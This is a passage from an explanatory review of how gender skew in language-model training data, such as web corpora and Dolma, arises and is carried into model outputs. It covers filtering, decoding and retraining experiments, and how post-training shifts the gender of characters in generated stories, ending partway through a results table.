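In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) counted mentions of named people in English pages from Common Crawl's August 2024 release. Women received 21.5% of the mentions. The true share may be higher, because the method detects only people with a Wikipedia page, and Wikipedia covers more men than women. It also misses unnamed people, such as "my sister" or "the woman next door."

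The imbalance is also strong in edited media. *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025) reports that men received 61% of the mentions and 62% of the direct quotations in 10,019 news texts from 2023. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) cites a finding that 80.5% of characters with jobs on American television and in family films are male. It also cites an international study of films, which found that women made up 15.7% of doctors and 77.8% of nurses. Thaler and colleagues found that mentions of men also outnumber mentions of women near most job titles in Dolma, although Gadhia and colleagues found slightly more female than male words in Olmo 3's instruction data.

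The ratio of masculine to feminine words can change with the language of a text, even when the people described are the same. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to identify the nouns and pronouns that refer to people in four Spanish datasets. The ratio of masculine to feminine words was between 4 to 1 and 6 to 1 in the Spanish text, and between 1 to 1 and 3.5 to 1 in English translations of the same text.

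Much of this difference probably comes from Spanish grammar, which traditionally uses the masculine plural for mixed groups. "Doctores" can mean male doctors or doctors of both genders, and Derner and colleagues count it as masculine either way. Their reason is that writers can now name both groups, as in "doctoras y doctores". A reader who knows the convention may still picture a mixed group, and the count alone can't show whether a language model learns to do the same.

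Word associations give some idea of how writers describe women and men. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large public training corpus, reports that "military", "criminal" and "offensive" are associated more with male pronouns, while "little", "married", "sexual" and "happy" are associated more with female ones. The average sentiment around the two sets of pronouns was about the same. The male list is unflattering, but the lists link men to public life and conflict, and women to family and sex.

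Age is also part of the pattern. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that in FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web text, "young" appears disproportionately with "women", and "dating" is more closely associated with "woman" than with "man". Mother Jones' *It's True* (2025) describes a Berkeley study of the same tendency to portray women as young in images and text from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. According to the article, stock photos can show equal numbers of women and men in a profession but still make the women look younger.

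### Age, class, country and dialect

The women who appear in training text are disproportionately Western. Stranisci and Hardmeier divided the people in their sample into Westerners and a "post-colonial" group, meaning people from formerly colonized countries and certain ethnic minorities in the West. Post-colonial women received only 4% of all mentions, compared with 17% for Western women and 67% for Western men. The ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia are an even narrower group: seven US presidents, two major figures in Christianity, and Queen Victoria (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*).

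The people who select text for a corpus can be as unrepresentative as its writers. OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose web pages for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 59% of Reddit's users were between 18 and 29. In a public reconstruction of the GPT-2 corpus, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. The most common sites were mainstream British and American news outlets, so young Reddit users were often recommending articles by professional journalists.

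Training text also comes unevenly from different countries. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that computers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages in C4. India, with one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%. These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a website for Nigerian readers may well run on an American server.

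African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, is almost absent from the training text. Deas, Vente and colleagues (*Data Caricatures*, 2025) searched 12 public training corpora with an automatic classifier. In most of them, it labeled between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents as African American Language. The true share is probably lower, because native speakers who read a sample of these documents from C4 found no features of the dialect in more than half. Many of those were lists of search terms or musicians' names.

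Some of the genuine examples were hip-hop lyrics, which differ from everyday speech. Deas and colleagues also report that more than a quarter of the C4 texts in this dialect may be unsuitable for a chatbot to imitate and may reinforce stereotypes. This figure is less reliable, since the readers agreed no better than chance on which texts were stereotypical. A model trained on such a corpus would have little ordinary conversation to learn from about how Black women speak or write.

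### How filtering changes the mix

Developers filter out much of the text they collect, which can change who writes and who is described in the text that remains. The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes any page containing a listed word. The blocklist for the C4 dataset includes "sex" and "porn" and was first used to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search engine. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the pages it removed into 50 topics, the largely sexual topics accounted for only 31% of the pages. Other topics included medicine, health, law and politics.

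The rule against obscenity was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a hand-checked sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those with the word "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, but they show that such a rule can also remove ordinary information about gay people's lives.

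The blocklist also removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned. The gap is too wide to dismiss, although song lyrics probably account for part of it, and Dodge and colleagues used the same dialect classifier that performed poorly in the later study by Deas and colleagues.

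GPT-3's quality filter was a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and Reddit-recommended pages from random web pages, so it gave higher scores to text resembling those three sources. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter and tested it on articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher.

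The filter scored an opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election about 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. Kuntz and Silva cite research showing that women use more pronouns than men on average, so a filter like this could reduce women's share of the text without any reference to gender. Nobody has shown that it does, and the school newspaper study had no data on the writers' gender.

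In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied ten filters using the "about me" and "about us" pages of 10.3 million websites. They grouped the sites by topic, and the most typical words in one group were "fashion" and "women". A set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, which check features such as length and repetition, removed 47% of the pages in this group but 19% of those about law. The fashion sites contained many product lists and probably relied on pictures, so the rules were not necessarily removing women's prose.

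Lucy and colleagues also looked at how website owners described themselves. In one test, they removed the 10% of pages that a classifier rated least like Wikipedia. This cut 20% of the pages by people who called themselves "momma", twice the average rate. When they instead kept only the 10% of pages most like those recommended on Reddit, 34% of software engineers' pages remained. These results may point to an effect on women, but the filters also removed many pages by home inspectors and estate agents. The researchers chose not to infer website owners' gender, partly because of the risk of error.

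Stranisci and Hardmeier compared several types of filter on the same text. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, and three automatic detectors of toxic language also removed mentions of women at the highest rate. Quality filters removed mentions of men at a higher rate than mentions of women. One trained on pages recommended on Reddit removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women.

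Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful content systematically worsen women's underrepresentation. Their removal rates imply that the blocklist would lower women's share of all mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%, while the quality filter would raise it to 24.7%. However, they applied the blocklist to single sentences, whereas C4 dropped entire pages, which could have had a larger effect.

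Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it is not among the most common occupations in the unfiltered sample. Removing these mentions leaves fewer women in the text, which could worsen the gender balance, but it may also improve how the text describes women by making the remaining descriptions less sexual.

### What developers disclose

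Outsiders can study these effects only when developers publish their data or describe it in detail. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that openness has declined. Early developers often named their sources, and some released both filtered and unfiltered versions of their data. Recent reports usually describe the filters in a few general sentences. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filters for harmful text in the reports for Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing how it built its dataset. The Allen Institute's Olmo models are among the exceptions to this decline in openness.

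Developers who report on gender in their training data, as Google did for PaLM and Meta for Llama 2, have published counts of gendered words. These counts show who appears in the text but not who wrote it. Even in a fully public corpus, the author's gender is unknown for most pages.

Olmo 3's developers disclose that they used prompts from the WildChat collection, so the model learns partly from people who chose to use an earlier chatbot. Women are less likely than men to use generative AI, according to research covered in eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*. In one part of the study, researchers offered more than 17,000 adults in Kenya help with getting access to ChatGPT, and women were still 13.1% less likely to take it up. The researchers warn that models trained on usage data would learn too little about women's needs. This gap may have changed because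 chatbot use has grown quickly, and outsiders can't tell how much users' conversations contribute to training when a company keeps its training mix secret.

Some training text, including many of Olmo 3's example answers, has no human author. The largest source in C4 was Google's patent website, which uses machine translation for patents in other languages. Dodge and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English.

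Machine-written text can add gender that the original author didn't specify. Kuntz and Silva describe an experiment in which a language model translated 56 software development tasks from Finnish, which has no gendered pronouns. The model used "she" most of the time for only four of the tasks, all of which involved mentoring or communicating with colleagues. If translations like these end up in a later training corpus, anyone who counts words in it will treat these pronouns as evidence of how people write.

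## How skewed text becomes skewed replies

Whether a person or a machine wrote a pronoun, a language model learns from it in the same way, by moving its predictions toward the proportions in the text. Suppose 70% of the sentences that begin "The engineer said that" continue with "he" and 30% with "she". If the model gives "he" a probability of p, its average loss on that word (the quantity that training minimizes) is

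loss = −0.7 × ln(p) − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when p is 0.7. It rises to 0.69 when p is 0.5 and to 0.76 when p is 0.9, so a model that exaggerated the skew to 0.9 would score worse than one that guessed evenly. The training objective explains why a model copies a skew, but not why its replies would be more skewed than the text.

Real models can't match every proportion in their training text exactly, because most sentence openings are rare or new and a model has to generalize from similar text. For an unusual job, it may rely on what it learned about related jobs or about people in general, and most corpora mention men more often than women.

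### How choosing likely words enlarges a skew

After training, the software still has to turn probabilities into words. If it draws words at random according to the model's probabilities, 70% of these engineers will be "he". If it always takes the likeliest word, which is called greedy decoding, all of them will be. A setting called temperature allows something in between. Temperatures below 1 make likely words even likelier, and with only two options the result is

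share of "he" = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

At a temperature (T) of 0.5, this squares each probability, so the share of "he" is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. The same formula gives these shares for other starting points:

| Model's probability of "he" | Share at temperature 0.7 | Share at temperature 0.5 | Share with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 16% | 0% |
| 55% | 57% | 60% | 100% |
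| 70% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature also strengthens a skew toward "she". If "he" has a 30% chance for a job, that chance falls further. An even split stays even at any temperature, so lowering the temperature can strengthen a stereotype the model has already learned, but it can't create one.

Whole stories are less sensitive to these settings than the table suggests. In *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote female protagonists in 78.6% of stories at temperature 1 and in 81.7% with greedy decoding. If each story had depended on a single pronoun choice with a 78.6% chance of "she", greedy decoding would have made every protagonist a woman. Most prompts probably led to the same gender nearly every time. If four in five prompts nearly always produce a woman and the rest nearly always produce a man, lowering the temperature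 changes little.

Older studies disagree even about the direction of the effect. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) found disproportionately high bias when GPT-2 used greedy decoding. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) found that greedy decoding scored lower than random sampling on several bias measures, including one based on gendered words. Beam search, which compares several partial sentences and keeps the most probable ones, scored lowest.

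Repetitive text may explain part of the disagreement. Samples from one early model in the 2021 study contained 440 different words with greedy decoding, compared with 1,235 under a form of random sampling. Bland, repetitive sentences leave fewer opportunities to describe women and men differently, even if the model's underlying associations are the same.

### Amplification in a fantasy game

A chatbot trained on conversations from LIGHT, the fantasy game in which 73% of the gendered words are masculine, clearly favored men. Dinan and colleagues had first trained the model on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments. After both rounds of training, they gave it conversations it had not seen and compared its next line with the one a person had written. In 7.6% of these cases, the person's reply contained female words but no male ones, yet nearly 78% of the model's gendered words in those cases were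 male.

In one conversation, a character calls another an angel and asks for her name, and she answers, "My name is Abigail!" The model continued with "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom." Across the whole test, "king" and "knight" were the only gendered nouns among the model's 20 most frequent words, excluding words like "the" and "of".

Dinan and colleagues call this amplification, but the 78% needs careful interpretation because a person's reply is only one of many reasonable replies. Someone talking to Abigail might well mention a king. The 78% is also close to the 73% in the training text. The model seems to have used the game's overall mix of words when a different mix would have suited the conversation better.

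That could happen because the model was too weak to use a clue like "Abigail" well, or because its decoding method favored common words. Dinan and colleagues used beam search and note that such models overuse frequent words and generic phrases. They didn't report the same test with random sampling, so their result can't separate the two causes. The increase was small for offensive language, which a classifier found in 14.25% of the model's replies and 13% of the human ones.

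### From Dolma to Olmo's output

Thaler and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale, between the Dolma corpus and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo base model. In Dolma, female words outnumbered male ones near only 28 of the 220 job titles, and homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%. The model's output broadly followed the corpus from job to job but was more skewed overall. Its average distance from an even split was 0.35, compared with 0.25 in the corpus.

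The results for groups of jobs show what kind of skew this was:

| Type of job | Distance from an even split in Dolma | Distance in Olmo's output | Change in women's share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.21 | 0.35 | −15.7 |
| Installation and repair | 0.27 | 0.40 | −14.1 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.09 | 0.20 | −12.6 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | −5.7 |
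| Personal care and service | 0.08 | 0.02 | −5.6 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | +2.7 |

Women's share fell in nearly every job group. Personal care jobs leaned female in Dolma, so the shift toward men brought them closer to an even split. If a preference for likely words had caused the change, women's share of these jobs should have risen. The model mostly shifted toward men in general and did not exaggerate every stereotype.

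Thaler and colleagues also compared four decoding methods: plain random sampling at temperature 1, sampling at temperature 0.7, and two methods that exclude unlikely words. Together, the decoding method and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variance in the female share of the output.

Decoding could still have had an effect despite that figure. Suppose women's share varies across jobs and prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and one of the four settings lowers it by 7 points everywhere. The choice of setting would explain only about 2% of the variance, because the differences between jobs are much larger. Thaler and colleagues didn't test greedy decoding, which in theory has the strongest effect.

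A better argument against the decoding explanation is that the amplification appeared under all four settings, including plain sampling at temperature 1. That setting doesn't change the model's probabilities, so the extra skew must come from those probabilities or from how the researchers counted.

There are two plausible reasons why a chatbot's replies seem to amplify the gender skew in its training text. A model that is unsure about a particular job may lean on the general surplus of men in that text. The way researchers count gendered words could also matter, because some of the words near a job title refer to someone else. In "The plumber fixed her sink", for example, "her" probably refers to a customer. Counting such sentences could make the text look more balanced than the plumbers it describes, while the model's replies are more likely to be about the plumber. Some of the apparent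 amplification may therefore come from counting gender differently in the text and the replies.

### Changing the text and retraining the model

A correlation between training text and a model's output can't show which feature of the text affects the output. Pages about engineering may differ from pages about nursing in many ways besides their pronouns. To isolate the effect of pronouns, researchers have to change only the pronouns and retrain the model.

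*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of models designed for such experiments. The team trained all the models on public text in a known order and saved many intermediate versions, so they could return to a late point in training and repeat the rest with altered text. They replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of training, about 21 billion tokens, for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried changing the last 21%.

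Every retrained model chose the stereotyped pronoun less often on Biderman and colleagues' version of WinoBias, the test of pronouns and occupations. The largest model went from favoring stereotyped answers to favoring anti-stereotyped ones. Bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to more and less stereotyped sentences, though the researchers warn that this test may be unreliable. The models' general ability to predict text barely declined.

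This is strong evidence that changing the pronouns in training text affects a model's choices, even when most of its training is over. It is weaker evidence that the change removed stereotypes about particular jobs, because Biderman and colleagues moved pronouns only toward "she" rather than balancing them. A model that had only learned to prefer "she" would contradict the stereotype for carpenters and match it for nurses. On a test with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs, its score would move toward the middle, as it would if the model had forgotten the stereotypes. A general preference would not easily explain why the largest model went past the middle, so its associations with jobs may have changed too.

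In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) address this problem with a more targeted experiment on two Olmo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, at an early point in pretraining. They first found pairs of WinoBias sentences that a model answered correctly when the pronoun fit the stereotype and incorrectly when it didn't. In the batch of text the model was trained on just before it showed this bias, they then found the documents that mentioned the professions in those sentences and swapped only the pronouns that fit the stereotype. They changed male pronouns to female ones in documents about mostly male jobs and, in a separate run, female pronouns to male ones in documents about mostly female jobs. They then retrained the model on the altered batch, starting from a version saved before it was trained on the original.

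The changes affected 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents in a batch, but only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens. Even so, the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences shrank in both models and for both kinds of job. The male-to-female and female-to-male swaps each reduced the bias they targeted, and a general preference for "she" could not produce both results. The smaller model started with more bias and improved more.

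Nadkarni and colleagues chose test sentences on which the models were biased at one point, and some of that bias would probably have disappeared by chance if the same training were repeated. They guarded against this by also retraining on the original text and comparing the results. They repeated each run three times because even identical runs gave slightly different models. The test sample was still small, with 82 and 91 pairs for the smaller model and only 29 and 18 for the larger one.

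Some bias remained after the swaps, but it may still have come from the data. The models had already been trained on a large amount of unaltered text, and the swaps covered only documents that named the profession. A document about "coding" or "the ward" could teach a model something about programmers or nurses without using either word.

An experiment on factual knowledge in the same paper suggests how much such indirect evidence can matter. When Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the models learned fewer of the facts but still did far better than a simple guessing strategy. When they removed every document that mentioned either half, the models stopped learning the facts altogether. Counting which words appear together therefore captures only part of what a model learns from its text. The same is probably true of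 gender, though nobody ran the equivalent test for stereotypes.

Both experiments changed only part of pretraining. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, instead trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words, including children's books, subtitles and speech to children. In this corpus, male terms were twice as common as female ones. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, a technique called counterfactual data augmentation. This made the corpus about 59% larger.

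A model trained on the original text picked up bias early. Training on the balanced text largely prevented the bias from growing but slightly reduced language ability. To check whether the extra text was responsible, Trhlik and colleagues trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. It lost a similar amount of ability, but its bias fell only slightly, so most of the reduction in bias came from balancing the gendered words. However, these models fill in missing words rather than write replies, and the bias score combined gender with other kinds of stereotype.

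### When models depart from the counts

If a model chose between the forms of each word only by how often they appeared in its training text, it would rarely produce the less common form. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, tested this in systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. In Italian, the "become" in "I have become a student" can be translated as "diventato" (masculine) or "diventata" (feminine). On average, masculine forms made up about 70% of such words in the training text.

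The main system studied often went against those counts, largely because of the speaker's voice. When it chose a feminine form, that form was the rarer one in the training text in 85.5% to 92.1% of cases, depending on the language. The masculine "diventato" made up 57% of the combined uses of "diventato" and "diventata" in the training text, yet for one female speaker the system gave "diventata" a probability of 99%.

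This rules out the simplest theory, that the model reproduces a fixed skew for each word, but the data could still be the cause. The training recordings paired voices with gendered words, so a system that learned from them should choose feminine forms more often when it detects a voice like those of the women in the recordings. The relevant frequency is how often a word appears with that kind of voice, which a count over the whole corpus doesn't measure.

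Conti and colleagues also removed the information from the audio to see what the system would choose without it. Its average preference for masculine forms was then between 74% and 81%, higher than in the training text. These figures are the model's probabilities, so decoding could not have caused the increase. But a second group of systems, trained on the same corpus with a different design, had a masculine preference of only 63% to 64%, slightly below the level in the text. Whether a system amplifies the skew in its training data can therefore depend on its design. The test is artificial, so the exact percentages may not hold in normal use.

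The systems also differed in how well they used the voice. The main one chose the correct form for 77% to 81% of the feminine words, and the others for 39% to 50%. Systems that used the context poorly misgendered women far more often. Their errors resemble that of the model in LIGHT that did not use the name Abigail.

Training data makes it harder to explain how models treat sentences that give almost no clue about gender. Belem and colleagues found that, across their tests, models were neutral between "he" and "she" in only 9% to 41% of such sentences. Men are mentioned more often than women in the training text, so a preference for "he" would be unsurprising, but in a set of very short sentences several models preferred "she". For the Olmo model with 7 billion parameters, the share of sentences favoring "she" was 48 percentage points higher than the share favoring "he". Mistral's Mixtral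 model favored "he" by 52 points.

Small changes to the corpus also had unpredictable effects. The largest Pythia model favored "she" by 21 points on these short sentences, while a version trained on the same corpus without near-duplicate documents favored it by 49 points. Removing duplicates made some of the other Pythia models more neutral and others less so. Model size had no consistent effect either.

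Belem and colleagues looked for hidden patterns in the sentences and found no obvious ones, so they suggest that the preferences may not be a simple effect of the training data. But their method does not rule out such an effect. It checked words one at a time, so it could miss combinations of neutral words that together suggest a woman or a man. ChatGPT wrote the short sentences, which may also have given them a style that some models associate with one gender.

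Another possibility is that chance matters more when the training text has no strong gender pattern. If thousands of sentences link nurses with "she", most models will learn the link. If nothing in a sentence suggests either gender, a model's preference may depend on details such as the order of the training text or the random numbers the model started with. This would fit the finding that all the models leaned male on WinoBias sentences but disagreed on sentences about everyday topics. Training many copies of one model on identical text would test this.

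### From pronoun tests to conversation

The retraining experiments show that changing gendered words in the training text changes which gendered words a model predicts. This result probably applies best to replies in which a chatbot has to choose a person's gender, such as a story about an unnamed engineer. Even in those replies, post-training can override what the base model learned. In tests by Gadhia and colleagues, post-training made female characters much more likely.

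Ordinary conversations also contain more clues than a WinoBias sentence. A user may mention a wife, give a name or describe a colleague as "he". Results from the translation systems suggest that a good model will use such clues even when they conflict with its general tendency, so the skew from pretraining may matter less once the conversation makes someone's gender clear. Other stereotypes can remain, however, so a chatbot that correctly calls a user "she" could still recommend a lower salary to her than to a man.

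The three retraining studies compared the probabilities of words and sentences in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. None of them measured advice, tone or replies to users, and earlier research found that the word associations such tests detect often fail to predict how a system behaves in use. The experiments also changed only who appears in the text, leaving the rest of each document the same, including what people do and how they treat each other. If a secretary in a novel laughs politely when her boss insults her, swapping the pronouns produces a male secretary who does the same, and a model trained on both versions can still learn that this is how secretaries respond.

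## What instruction tuning and preference training change

Turning a base model into an assistant can replace a surplus of men in its stories with a surplus of women, but it does much less to change which jobs the model links with each gender. The most detailed evidence comes from Gadhia and colleagues, who tested the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and the versions after instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They collected 19,200 short stories about workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university degree, at four temperatures. Half of the stories came from prompts that stated the worker's gender, and half from prompts that left it open.

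### More women, but in the same jobs

When the prompt left gender open, each stage of post-training raised the odds of a female character (the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man). Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the base model's characters in a given job were women, the full increase would raise that share to about 76%.

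The differences between jobs were far larger. A secretary's odds of being a woman were 8.21 times an artist's, while a carpenter's were 0.006 times an artist's. Tripling such low odds changes little. If 1% of the base model's carpenters were women, about 3% of the final model's would be.

Post-training also strengthened the base model's tendency to overrepresent women. Before any tuning, Olmo 3 gave women a larger share than they have in the US workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered for the study. After tuning, women were overrepresented in all but the most male-dominated of the 15 jobs, and the gap grew at each stage. A university degree roughly doubled the odds of a woman. The estimated effect of temperature implies that raising it from the lowest setting (0.2) to the highest (1.0) would cut those odds by about 60%.

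Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found a similar pattern in ten finished models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Google's Gemini. For each of 106 occupations, they asked each model 75 times for the opening of a story about a worker, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did in only 5.

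To see whether the order of the jobs was still stereotyped, Chen and colleagues ranked them by their share of male characters. They compared this ranking with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems, and with US workforce figures. Their measure, Kendall's tau, looks at every pair of jobs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2, tau was 0.74 with the ratings (about 87% of pairs in the same order) and 0.66 with the workforce (about 83%). All ten models matched the ratings better than the workforce, though only slightly for GPT-4o (0.57 versus 0.54). The ratings come from a 2003 study, so the models' stories reflect a fairly old view of men's and women's work, even though they contain many more women.

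Chen and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected for the shortage of women in the training text. They cite as evidence GPT-2 XL, which predates today's post-training methods and made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL is also much older and smaller than the other models and learned from different text, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning. Comparing versions of one model, as Gadhia and colleagues did, is a better test.

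### When the prompt states the worker's gender

A model can also treat women and men differently when it has no choice about a character's gender. To test this, Gadhia and colleagues compared stories that the same prompt had produced and measured how much their content varied. Post-training made stories about men much more varied but had little effect on stories about women. The table gives the results in standard deviations:

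| | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in variety since the base model, stories about men | +0.99 | +0.69 | +0.84 |
| Change in variety since the base model, stories about women | +0.27 | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Resulting gap (women minus men) | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.49 |

The last two changes for women are too small to distinguish from no change. In the base model, stories about women were more varied than stories about men by 0.23 standard deviations, so post-training reversed the gap.

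Sentiment and regard in the stories also fell for both genders after post-training, perhaps because the tuned models wrote more about the hardships that the prompt asked for. By the last stage, sentiment had fallen by 1.63 standard deviations for men and 1.23 for women. Gender mattered less than other details, such as education and occupation. In the base model, women scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than men on regard. A university degree added 0.54 across all versions, and teachers scored more than two standard deviations above mechanics.

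The gap in variety did not appear in stories where the model chose the gender itself, and in those stories sentiment fell slightly more for women than for men. When the prompt specifies a gender, the model may make gender part of the plot. For example, a tuned model asked for stories about a female mechanic might repeatedly write about a woman proving herself in a man's trade, but give a male mechanic a wider range of problems. That would also be a stereotype, but the variety score doesn't show which plots the model repeated.

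### Can the tuning data explain the shift?

Thaler and colleagues saw an even clearer reversal in the first Olmo model, whose base version favored men in most jobs. They compared it with a version after instruction tuning and another that had also been through preference training. The average distance from an even gender split fell from 0.35 to 0.21 after instruction tuning, then rose to 0.25 after preference training, by which point women outnumbered men in most jobs. This table shows how far women's share of the output was above or below their share in Dolma, the pretraining corpus, in percentage points:

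| Type of job | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |

Women make up about 19% of architecture and engineering workers in Dolma and about 70% in the final model's output. Their share of construction and repair workers changed much less, so manual jobs remained the most male.

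Thaler and colleagues suggest that more balanced tuning data caused the shift. In the instruction-tuning set, 61% of the gendered words that appeared with job titles were male. A model that matched this text would give women about 39% of the jobs. The data could therefore explain why the base model's strong skew toward men shrank, but not why women became the majority.

The explanation also fails for some types of job. In the instruction-tuning set, 72% of the gendered words for computing jobs were male, the highest share of any group, yet the tuned model split these jobs almost evenly between men and women. For installation and repair jobs, 52% of the gendered words were female, but the tuned model still made most of the workers men.

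Preference training could push a model further than the proportions in its data. DPO, which both Olmo models went through, doesn't aim to match those proportions. It tries to increase the margin between the better and the worse answer:

margin = log [P(better) / P₀(better)] − log [P(worse) / P₀(worse)]

P is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and P₀ is that probability when this stage began. If the better answers use "he" less often than the worse ones, training can push the model away from "he" even when men outnumber women in both sets of answers.

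In the preference data for the first Olmo model, Thaler and colleagues measured an average gender imbalance of 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones, with more male words in both. The smaller imbalance in the accepted answers makes preference training a plausible cause of the overcorrection. But the averages don't show whether the difference occurred in answers about workers, and Thaler and colleagues didn't analyze the tuning data in depth.

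For Olmo 3, the word counts explain even less. Female words outnumber male words by 7.7% in its instruction-tuning set, or odds of about 1.08 to 1, but instruction tuning multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.31. Mentions of the 15 occupations are mostly male, which should have pushed the model toward male characters.

The audit doesn't rule out the tuning data as the cause. Gadhia and colleagues labeled the gender of workers in the users' requests, but instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to write the answers. They also didn't audit the preference pairs, though these can't explain the first and largest increase, which came before preference training.

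### Explanations that word counts can miss

A few relevant examples could change a model's stories without much effect on the overall count of gendered words. Suppose that 2% of the gendered words in the tuning set come from answers that invent a person whose gender the user left open, and that 80% of those words are female. If 51.3% of the remaining gendered words are female, the overall share is 51.9%, the same as Gadhia and colleagues found. The model could still learn from those few answers that a worker of unspecified gender is usually a woman.

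AI-written answers are one plausible source of such examples. The Olmo 3 team used answers from GPT-4.1, and Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same company, strongly favored female characters. If GPT-4.1 does the same, Olmo 3 may have learned the pattern from its answers. The base model may also have learned some of it from machine-written text in its pretraining data. In that case, the data would have caused the shift, but the surplus of women would have originated in another company's training.

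The prompts may account for part of the measured change. Gadhia and colleagues gave the base model the beginning of a text to continue and the tuned versions a request. Thaler and colleagues changed their prompts in a similar way. The increase from the base model to the first tuned version therefore reflects both the training and the new wording. The three tuned versions of Olmo 3 received the same prompts, and between the first and last of them the odds of a woman rose by a factor of only about 1.36. The uncertainty ranges for these versions overlap considerably.

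Gadhia and colleagues' open prompts also listed gender among the details to fill in. Gao and Kreiss found that mentioning gender can shift a model's pronouns, so this wording may have raised the share of women in every version, including the base model. That effect might help explain why the base version of Olmo 3 leaned female, whereas the first Olmo had leaned male.

Alternatively, the model may generalize from examples that have little to do with fiction. Tuning data trains it to act as a helpful assistant that avoids prejudice, and people who write that way in the pretraining text may also choose female engineers and doctors for their examples. This would fit the theory of Marks and colleagues that post-training refines a character the model already learned in pretraining. The shift would then come from both stages, and counting pronouns in the tuning set would not reveal this.

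Because the Olmo 3 data is public, outsiders could run experiments to distinguish between these explanations. Giving all four versions both kinds of prompt would show how much the wording matters. Researchers could also count gendered words only in answers that invent a person, then swap the genders in those answers and repeat the tuning. If most of the new model's characters were men, those answers would be the main cause. If most were still women, researchers could next remove the examples about fairness and safety.

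### Animal stories still favor males

Post-training has not given chatbots a preference for female characters in general. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a farm. They used seven kinds of animal, including bears, cats and mice, and collected 23,800 continuations of up to three sentences. A program identified the pronouns that referred to the animal. For comparison, 1,327 readers of the online magazine *The Pudding* had completed a nearly identical story about a river.

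| Writer | No gender given | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
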